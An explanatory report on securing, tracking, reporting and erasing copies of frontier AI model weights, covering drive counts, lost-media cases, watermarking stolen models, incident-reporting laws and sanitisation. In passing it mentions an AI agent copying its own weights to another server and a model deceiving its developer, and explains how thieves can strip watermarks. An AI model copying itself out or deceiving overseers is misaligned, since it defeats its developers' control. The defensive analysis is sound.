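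Nobody should move drives during the count. If someone moves one from Safe 3 to Safe 5 partway through, the counters may count it twice or miss it. For drives on loan, the developer needs the borrower to confirm again that they have the drive, because a receipt shows only who had it on the day the receipt was issued.

The custodian can open the safe but should not count the drives in it, because a custodian who has lost a drive has a reason to record it as present. Two other people should count, at least one of them from outside the custodian's team, and neither should be able to edit the register or print labels. They should write down the serial numbers they see without looking at the register, because people who work from a printed list tend to start ticking everything on it, particularly after a few hundred drives. A program can then compare their list with the register.

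### How many drives to check

Counting 400 drives at a minute each takes almost seven hours, so a manager may prefer to check 40 at random. If four drives are missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × 357/397) ≈ 34%

Each fraction is the chance that one more missing drive is among the 360 that nobody checks. If only one drive is missing, the chance of noticing is 40 in 400, or 10%. To have a 95% chance of noticing a loss, the counters would have to check 211 drives if four are missing and 380 if one is.

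Repeating the sample every month would give a 72% chance of finding a single missing drive within a year, but by then the camera footage would be long gone. Sampling suits a warehouse that can tolerate losing 1% of its stock, but the developer should count every drive because a single one may hold the whole model.

Sampling makes more sense for slower checks. Someone who steals a drive can leave another in its place with a copied label, like the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment. To catch this, staff have to connect the drive, read its electronic serial number and hash its contents. This takes 17 minutes for each 2 TB container, or about 11 hours for 40 drives and more than 110 for all 400. The team should draw the 40 at random after locking the safes, so that nobody can prepare.

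Counting the drives and checking their hashes can confirm that they are present and unaltered, but not whether someone has copied them. An insider could take a drive home on Tuesday evening, copy it and return it on Wednesday morning. More frequent counts limit how long a drive can be away, but a thief needs only 17 minutes.

### Two false endings at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which now runs OpenAI's o3 model, has had two well-documented scares over missing storage media. The official accounts show that the laboratory's records failed in opposite ways in the two cases.

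In 2000 Los Alamos National Laboratory lost two hard drives containing data on nuclear weapons. They belonged to a team trained to deal with nuclear emergencies, such as a terrorist bomb, which kept them in a vault. An inventory on 7 April recorded them as present. On the night of 7 May, with a wildfire approaching, staff went to the vault to move the drives to safety and couldn't find them. The fire then closed the laboratory, and its managers did not tell the Energy Department about the loss until 1 June. On 16 June, searchers found the drives behind a photocopier, in an area they had searched before.

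The drives had been out of place for at least 40 days and possibly for 70. Investigators found no evidence of spying but never established who had taken the drives or how they got behind the photocopier. The department had relaxed its rules for tracking secret material in the early 1990s, and people with access to the vault could take a drive without signing for it. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress who reviewed the case for the energy secretary, concluded that security had lapsed, although it was unclear what had happened to the drives.

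The chain of custody was broken. The register correctly listed the drives, but nobody could say who had them after 7 April. Recovering the drives didn't repair the chain, and an inventory on 17 June would have found nothing wrong.

The second scare began on 7 July 2004, when the laboratory reported that two disks of classified data were missing. Its director stopped almost all work on 16 July, partly because of the disks and partly because a laser had injured a student's eye that week. Some work did not resume for months. In January 2005 the Energy Department announced that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks that nobody ever made.

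GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 2005 that nobody could calculate the cost of the shutdown with certainty. The laboratory estimated it at about $121 million, and the National Nuclear Security Administration estimated it at $370 million. The false entries were one of the causes, and they led to a long search for objects that could not be found.

A developer can prevent false entries by requiring evidence that an item exists before giving it a number. The register entry for drive PX-204417 includes the hash of its encrypted container, and nobody can compute that hash until the container has been written. A developer that prints labels and creates matching entries in advance risks the same false entries as in 2004.

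### After a loss

Most mismatches in a count have ordinary explanations, such as a drive in the wrong safe. The developer should therefore set a time limit for a quick search, perhaps two hours, after which the drive counts as lost. Without a limit, the people responsible will keep looking for another day, as they did at Los Alamos in 2000. The first steps after that are easy enough to take on every alarm, including false ones. Stopping work across the company is much more disruptive and should wait until someone has checked that the drive existed, since Los Alamos stopped work in 2004 over missing disks that turned out never to have existed.

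Suppose drive PX-204417 reached Site B without incident and Jonas Weber locked it in Safe 7 as a backup. On 31 December, when its register entry expires, two people doing the count find its space empty.

The security team first copies the register, the safe's log, the camera footage and the network logs to storage that nobody under investigation can change. Footage is the most urgent, because many systems record over it after a few weeks. The team also suspends routine deletion and tells as few people as possible until the copies are safe. Linwei Ding deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop the morning after Google cut off his network access.

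Next, the team establishes the last verified custodian, who may not be the last person named in the register.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Weber hashes the container and locks the drive in Safe 7 | Program output, safe's log |
| 14 December | A colleague marks the drive as present | Tick on a printed list |
| 21 December | Someone opens Safe 7 with Weber's code while he is on leave | Safe's log |
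| 31 December | Two counters find the space empty | Signatures, photograph |

The last firm evidence is from 3 December, so the team has to account for 28 days, not just 21 December. The tick a week before the 21st doesn't show that anyone read a serial number. Weber is the last verified custodian, so he is the person to ask, but he isn't necessarily the thief.

The team then works out what somebody with the drive could do. If the log accounts for every share of the key, the thief has 2 TB of unreadable data. If one machine held the whole key and nobody can say who used that machine, the team should assume that the thief can run the model, remove its safeguards and publish it.

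Encrypting the remaining copies under a new key does not protect the lost container, which the old key will still open. The developer has to destroy every copy of the old key and change the key on any other drive that used it. It should also replace any passwords or access keys that were on the lost drive. If the old key may have leaked already, nothing the developer does to its own systems will protect the lost copy.

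### Recognising a stolen model

If the weights may be readable, the developer should start looking for them on model-sharing sites, file-sharing networks and cheap services that sell access to unnamed models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies of published weights, and that openly available models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution. A stolen model may therefore turn up under a new name and in a new format, with a hash that matches nothing in the register.

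The developer can recognise a missing model by a fingerprint, which is a feature the model already has, or by a watermark, which is a feature the developer adds in secret.

If the developer can download the suspect file, the easiest fingerprint to use is the weights themselves. Two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they have the same layout. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy remains very similar to the original. Rounding the weights to fewer bits also preserves the similarity. A thief can disguise it by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. The developer can often undo this by matching the units to those in the original.

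If the suspect model is available only through a website, the developer can ask both models unusual questions and compare their answers. This evidence is weaker because a rival may have trained its model on answers from the developer's public service, in which case the two models will give similar answers even though nobody stole any weights.

A watermark can give stronger evidence. One kind consists of tiny changes to the weights. Suppose the developer picks a billion of the example model's trillion weights and nudges each of them up or down, following a secret list, by one thousandth of the weights' typical spread. No single nudge is noticeable. To test a suspect file, the developer adds up the same billion weights, reversing the sign of those on the "down" list. In an unrelated model the ups and downs nearly cancel, whereas in a copy all the nudges add together. The total stands out from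 chance variation by a factor of:

0.001 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 32

Scores above 5 would almost never occur by accident, so the mark could still be visible after a good deal of damage.

The other kind of watermark is in the model's behaviour, so the developer can test for it without having the file. The developer trains the model to give odd replies to, say, 20 secret prompts. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each planted reply, the chance that it gives five or more of the 20 is about one in 65 billion. The developer could therefore still identify a stolen copy after the thief had destroyed 15 of the 20 marks.

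Enough further training can defeat all of these methods. Each round moves the weights further from the original and may overwrite the planted replies, even if the thief doesn't know what they are. A thief with plenty of computing power can also train a new model on the stolen model's answers. The new model contains none of the stolen weights, so comparing weights will not reveal the theft, and the planted replies will probably be missing too unless the thief happened to use the secret prompts. This costs money and may make the model worse, but a state could afford it. A state might also never release the model, leaving the developer nothing to test.

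Marks in generated text are a different technology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that people can remove, forge or degrade these marks with fairly simple processing. A stolen model's output may also lack them, because the software that serves a model often adds the marks, and a thief who takes only the weights does not get that software.

If a developer gives each copy its own watermark to trace leaks, as Mistral may have done for its early customers, the copies are no longer identical and each needs its own manifest. Two recipients who compare their files can see where they differ and may be able to obscure the watermarks. Even an intact watermark identifies only the copy, so if it belongs to the drive in Safe 7, investigators still have to find out who opened the safe.

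The research is at an early stage. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models among the priorities for future work. A developer can reasonably add a watermark as an inexpensive precaution, but should not count on it.

### When the law requires a report

The developer also has to decide whom to tell. If the drive contains personal data about Europeans, the EU's data-protection law generally gives the developer 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk, which may be the case if the drive is well encrypted. Whom it must tell about missing weights depends on the rules for advanced AI in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, which differ on whether a theft that hasn't yet hurt anybody must be reported.

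California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". In the text that AGORA reproduces, one kind is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (unauthorised removal), "that results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Under this definition, the theft of a drive is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt or suffers other serious harm.

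The law's 24-hour emergency deadline covers critical safety incidents that could kill or badly hurt someone very soon. Even a dangerous theft is not a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone, so on a literal reading the emergency deadline doesn't apply to it either.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition, including the condition about death or injury. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore can't gain time in New York by putting off a formal conclusion. A large developer that fails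 to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has followed the same model. An engrossed draft of its SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly, has the same condition about death or injury. Its 72-hour deadline matches New York's, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The EU's Code of Practice is broader. Its full wording is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. Signatories must report a breach even if nobody is hurt, and a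 reasonably likely suspicion is enough to require a report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a theft of weights count before any harm? | No | No | Yes, under the Code's own definition |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| When the clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
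| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Suppose the team concludes on 4 January 2027 that someone stole drive PX-204417. A developer that has signed the EU Code should report the theft by 9 January. It owes no report to California or New York. If criminals then use the model to injure someone, and the developer learns of this on 2 March, it must report to New York by 5 March and to California by 17 March. The authorities in both states could first hear of the theft two months after the developer did.

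Even the EU rule is unclear in some cases. Its definition doesn't mention encryption, so taking an encrypted container from a safe appears to count, even if the taker can't read it. A courier's leaving a drive on a train is harder to classify, because no unauthorised person has taken anything from secure storage, at least until another passenger picks it up. A drive missing from Safe 7 may have been stolen or misfiled, so the developer has to judge how likely theft is.

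A larger difficulty is that the Code's glossary gives precedence to any definition in the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Theft of weights is not on that list. A company that wanted to stay silent could argue that a theft without further harm is not a serious incident, though it would have to explain why the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting such thefts. The safer reading is that the company should report the theft.

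A first report under the Code can be incomplete. It gives the dates, the chain of events, the model involved and the response so far, and the company records what it doesn't yet know. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The company must also keep the records for at least five years, much longer than most camera footage is kept.

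The loss of any copy of the weights that a thief might be able to read would be a better trigger for reporting than the injury that the American condition requires. The authorities can do most in the first days after a loss, when police might still recover the drive and hospitals or software companies could prepare. It may also be impossible to show that a stolen model contributed to a particular injury. The American condition does have some merit, because without a limit "unauthorised access" could cover every engineer whose permissions were a little too generous, and state offices might be overwhelmed by trivial reports.

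The California and New York laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The example model exceeds that threshold if it uses all its parameters for every token, but the version that uses 50 billion per token falls far below it. If criminals stole that version and killed someone with its help, neither law would require a report.

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public may learn little about incidents. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028.

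### Who checks the developer

A developer that never counts its drives will notice and report few losses, so it matters whether anyone outside the company checks. Two American schemes will soon bring in auditors.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Mascellino describes its four layers: internal controls on the companies' models, an internal team that tests the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December:

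- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors have no set date to finish, and they probably won't check physical storage such as safes. The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description would cover an AI agent that copies its own weights to another server, but not a technician who puts a drive in a rucksack. A company could include custody in its minimum standards, but the published commitments don't require it to.

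Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The state's emergency agency and attorney general can ask for the report itself.

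How much these audits reveal about custody will depend largely on what each developer has promised. According to Skadden, the Illinois law generally tracks those of California and New York, which require large developers to publish and follow their own practices for securing unreleased weights. An auditor can ask for the last twelve results if a developer has promised a monthly count, but has very little to test if the developer has promised only "industry-leading physical security".

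An auditor could test custody in a couple of days. They could pick 40 entries from the register and ask to see the drives, then pick 40 drives from the shelves and ask to see their entries. They could also follow the paperwork for one recent journey from safe to safe. The most revealing test would be to arrive unannounced, name a serial number and time how long the staff take to produce the drive.

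## Erasing copies and proving that they are gone

Every copy in the register has an expiry date, when somebody has to renew or erase it. Successful erasure leaves nothing to inspect, so the developer has to collect evidence of the erasure while destroying the copy.

### Ways to erase a drive

The current US guidance is NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced the 2014 edition. It defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A state laboratory may be able to recover data that a buyer of second-hand drives could not, so the developer first has to decide whom to guard against.

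NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88, 2025) sorts methods into Clear, which uses ordinary write commands, Purge, which should prevent recovery even with laboratory techniques, and Destroy. When NIST published the draft, it explained that it had replaced descriptions of individual techniques with advice to follow the latest technical standards. A technician therefore can't learn from a company policy of "erase to 800-88" what to do with a particular drive.

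Overwriting, the usual Clear technique, replaces the old data with zeros or random numbers. It works well on a hard disk because new data normally goes in the same place as the old. At 250 MB a second, overwriting an 8 TB disk takes about nine hours, and reading it back to check takes another nine.

Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives, such as the pocket drives that hold the example model. Flash memory wears out after a limited number of writes, so the drive's controller spreads writes across the memory. When a computer overwrites an address, the controller puts the new data in a fresh block, and the old data stays where it was until the controller clears that block. The drive also has spare blocks that the computer can't address. An 8 TB drive with 7% extra capacity would have 560 GB of spare space, enough for the whole example model at 4 bits per parameter. A program that reads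 every address and finds only zeros has not checked these spare blocks. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, also warns about using Clear on flash.

The drive's own purge command tells the controller to erase every block, including the spare ones. This is much faster than overwriting, but the developer has to trust the manufacturer's firmware. In 2011, Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested such commands by reading the drives' memory chips directly. Some worked well, but one drive reported success with all its data still in place. A portable drive's USB adapter may not pass the command on to the controller.

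Cryptographic erasure destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data where it is. It takes a moment, however large the file, and it also disables any duplicate of the encrypted container that a provider or thief may have made. It depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody ever wrote the weights to the drive unencrypted.
- No usable copy of the key survives. If any two of three shares can rebuild it, the developer must destroy at least two, along with any copies of them. If the key comes from a passphrase, anyone who remembers the passphrase can recreate it.
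- The encryption remains unbroken for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

The developer also needs to store the key somewhere it can be reliably erased. A 32-byte key saved on a laptop can survive in a spare flash block like any other data, so the key should be kept in a security chip designed to delete keys.

Physical destruction works if the pieces are small enough. For solid-state drives, the NSA's standard is particles of about 2 mm. A shredder made for hard disks may leave memory chips intact. A degausser, which erases tapes and hard disks with a powerful magnet, has no effect on flash memory.

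### What a destruction record should contain

According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide from the erasure company Blancco, a certificate under the new edition gives the device's maker, model and serial number, the method (such as "purge") and the technique (such as "block erase"). The edition also separates verification, which is checking that the technique ran properly, from validation, which is judging whether the result is good enough for data this sensitive. The drive that reported success in 2011 would have passed a check of its status message, but not a proper validation.

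For model weights, the record should also include the copy's register identifier, the approval, the time and place, the names of the operator and a witness, and what happened to each key share and to the remains of the drive. The operator should hash the encrypted container just before erasing it. Otherwise an insider could put a copied label on a blank drive, have that drive shredded in front of witnesses and keep the real one. Hashing the container takes 17 minutes and would reveal a blank drive, but an insider who has duplicated the container could still pass the check.

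### Five copies of the example model

Suppose drive PX-204417 never went missing, and the developer retires the example model on 31 December. The register lists five remaining copies. One is a 500 GB version, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, that a contractor has been running.

| Copy | How it ends | What the developer can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried drive, Safe 7 at Site B | Purge, then shredding to 2 mm | Container hash, serial number, fragments | Very little |
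| Backup on a hard disk at Site A | Overwriting, then shredding | Full read-back, serial number, fragments | Very little |
| Backup on tape at a storage firm | The firm shreds the tape | Serial number on the certificate | The firm shredded that tape |
| Encrypted cloud copy | Destruction of the key, then deletion | The security chip's record of the key | No other key exists; the provider deleted the file |
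| Compressed version on a contractor's server | The contractor deletes it | Almost nothing | The contractor deleted every copy, including backups |

The developer can verify the erasure of the first two copies itself. It could also verify the tape's destruction by sending an employee to watch the shredding, or by collecting the tape and shredding it at Site A.

The developer can't physically destroy the disks that hold the cloud copy. NIST (2025) added logical sanitisation to its draft for such settings, where the customer works through software. The provider may report that it has deleted the file, but the developer can't inspect the provider's replicas and backups. Destroying the encryption key is better evidence, provided the developer encrypted the weights before uploading them and can account for every copy of the key.

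The compressed version is the hardest to deal with. Only the parent field in the register connects it to the original model. The contractor's servers had the weights in readable form and may have written them to disk or included them in a backup. The developer can ask for a certificate of erasure and access logs, but even an honest contractor may not know about every copy.

### When a court wants the data kept

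The law may forbid a developer from erasing a copy. In the United States, a company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if a contract or its own policy calls for deletion.

OpenAI faced this conflict in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. In May 2025, a magistrate judge's order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025), directed the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws required deletion. A *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to go on preserving the logs it had already set aside. OpenAI may therefore have kept copies of conversations that users deleted that summer.

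Preserving a sample of records is less intrusive than preserving all of them. In July 2026, a judge ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs in a case about song lyrics, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). Most of these records are randomly selected, with half of the selection from before 28 January and half from the following eight weeks. Anthropic must also keep records from the period that contain certain relevant terms.

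Deleting data before anyone sues can also cause legal trouble. In 2022, a year before its first copyright lawsuit, OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2, two datasets of pirated books. LegalReader reports that, by OpenAI's own account, these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. OpenAI first gave the reason as "non-use", then argued that lawyer-client privilege covered its reasons. The magistrate judge ruled that it had given up the privilege, but a district judge reversed her in February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). The authors suing OpenAI therefore can't read its legal discussions of the deletion. But ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI copyright cases, notes that another judge had faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently in a general library.

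A developer can prepare for this conflict but can't remove it. The register should have a field for legal holds that states who imposed each one and what it covers, and the erasing software should be set to block deletion of any copy under hold. The destruction record should be written at the time and give the business reason, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. Each copy should also have its own encryption key. If a tape under hold shares a key with a cloud copy, destroying the key to erase the cloud copy also makes the tape unreadable, which destroys the evidence.

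### Orders to destroy data and models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to a 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, where the order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from illegally collected Facebook data. In January 2021, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete, within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed with improperly obtained user data. It had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. That penalty deters lying, but the statement can still be wrong if an executive sincerely believes an engineer deleted everything.

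The FTC now appears less keen on deletion as a remedy. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against the AI writing service Rytr as an undue burden on innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*), although that order was not about deleting a model. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador described data and algorithm deletion as among "the more extreme measures", though still an option (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*). The FTC does still order companies to delete data, and in June it required an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach that exposed 10.1 million students (Mealey's, 2026, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*).

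A case the FTC settled on the day Meador spoke shows how little proof can accompany a deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the settlement barred OkCupid and its owner from misrepresenting their privacy policies, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. Without a list of Clarifai's models and their training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether it deleted them all.

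The $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors covers only datasets. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and all copies made from them. Anthropic may keep scanned copies of the same books. The deadline for destruction is 30 days after final judgment, and Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. Existing duties to preserve evidence take priority over the requirement to destroy files.

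One author asked the court to order the deletion of AI models as well. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the court rejected this as beyond the scope of the settlement and noted Anthropic's statement that neither dataset was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The court entered judgment on 20 July 2026, which puts the deadline for destroying the files at 19 August. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, updated in September, had news about payments but none about the files. Anthropic may have destroyed them on time and told the lawyers privately. It may also have had to keep some as evidence, since at least one author who left the settlement is suing for destruction of the infringing copies, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*.

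To comply with the clause, Anthropic needs good records of where each file came from. Suppose it has two plain-text versions of a novel, one from a scan and one from a pirate library. It may keep the first but must destroy the second. The words may be nearly identical, and the hash of each text file may not match that of its source, so only a record of origin can show which file to destroy. The agreement doesn't require an inspection or a list of hashes, but the court kept the power to enforce it if the authors' lawyers doubt the certificate.

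### Technical proof of deletion

In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a method for getting stronger evidence than a signature that a small device, such as a sensor, has erased its data. The checker fills the device's entire memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then has the device prove that it still holds all that data.

For an 8 TB drive, the checker would write 8 TB of random numbers, which takes 67 minutes at 2 GB a second. It would then send a fresh random number and ask for a hash of that number and the drive's whole contents, taking about another 67 minutes. Random data can't be compressed, so a drive with exactly 8 TB of storage would have to discard the model to answer correctly. But real flash drives have spare blocks, where a dishonest manufacturer or an attacker who had altered the firmware could hide a compressed model.

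The method also requires the device to be cut off from all other devices. A cloud provider could put the random data on one disk, keep the model on another and answer every question correctly. The method could therefore strengthen the evidence that the carried drive has been erased, but not the cloud copy, and the developer can shred the drive anyway.

Security chips are more promising for copies held by others. A chip can create a key internally, never release it, and sign a statement when it deletes the key. If the only key to the cloud copy was in such a chip, the signed statement is good evidence that nobody can read that copy any more. The developer still has to trust the chip's maker. The statement also doesn't cover weights that a server had already decrypted, so it wouldn't show whether the contractor kept the compressed version.

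Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee in theory. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed in 2020 that someone holding a message encrypted in quantum particles can prove they have destroyed it, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. But the holder has to give this proof before decrypting the message, because decryption turns the contents into ordinary data that anyone can copy. A contractor who has run the model has already decrypted its weights, so this method can't prove that the contractor has erased them.

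None of these methods can show that no other copy exists. Suppose someone with the key copied the model from PX-204417 onto a private drive on 10 December. The shredded fragments, the chip's signed statement and the contractor's certificate would all be the same as if that copy had never been made. The developer can honestly certify that it has erased a particular drive, identified by its serial number, but the erasures alone don't give anyone grounds to certify that the model is gone.
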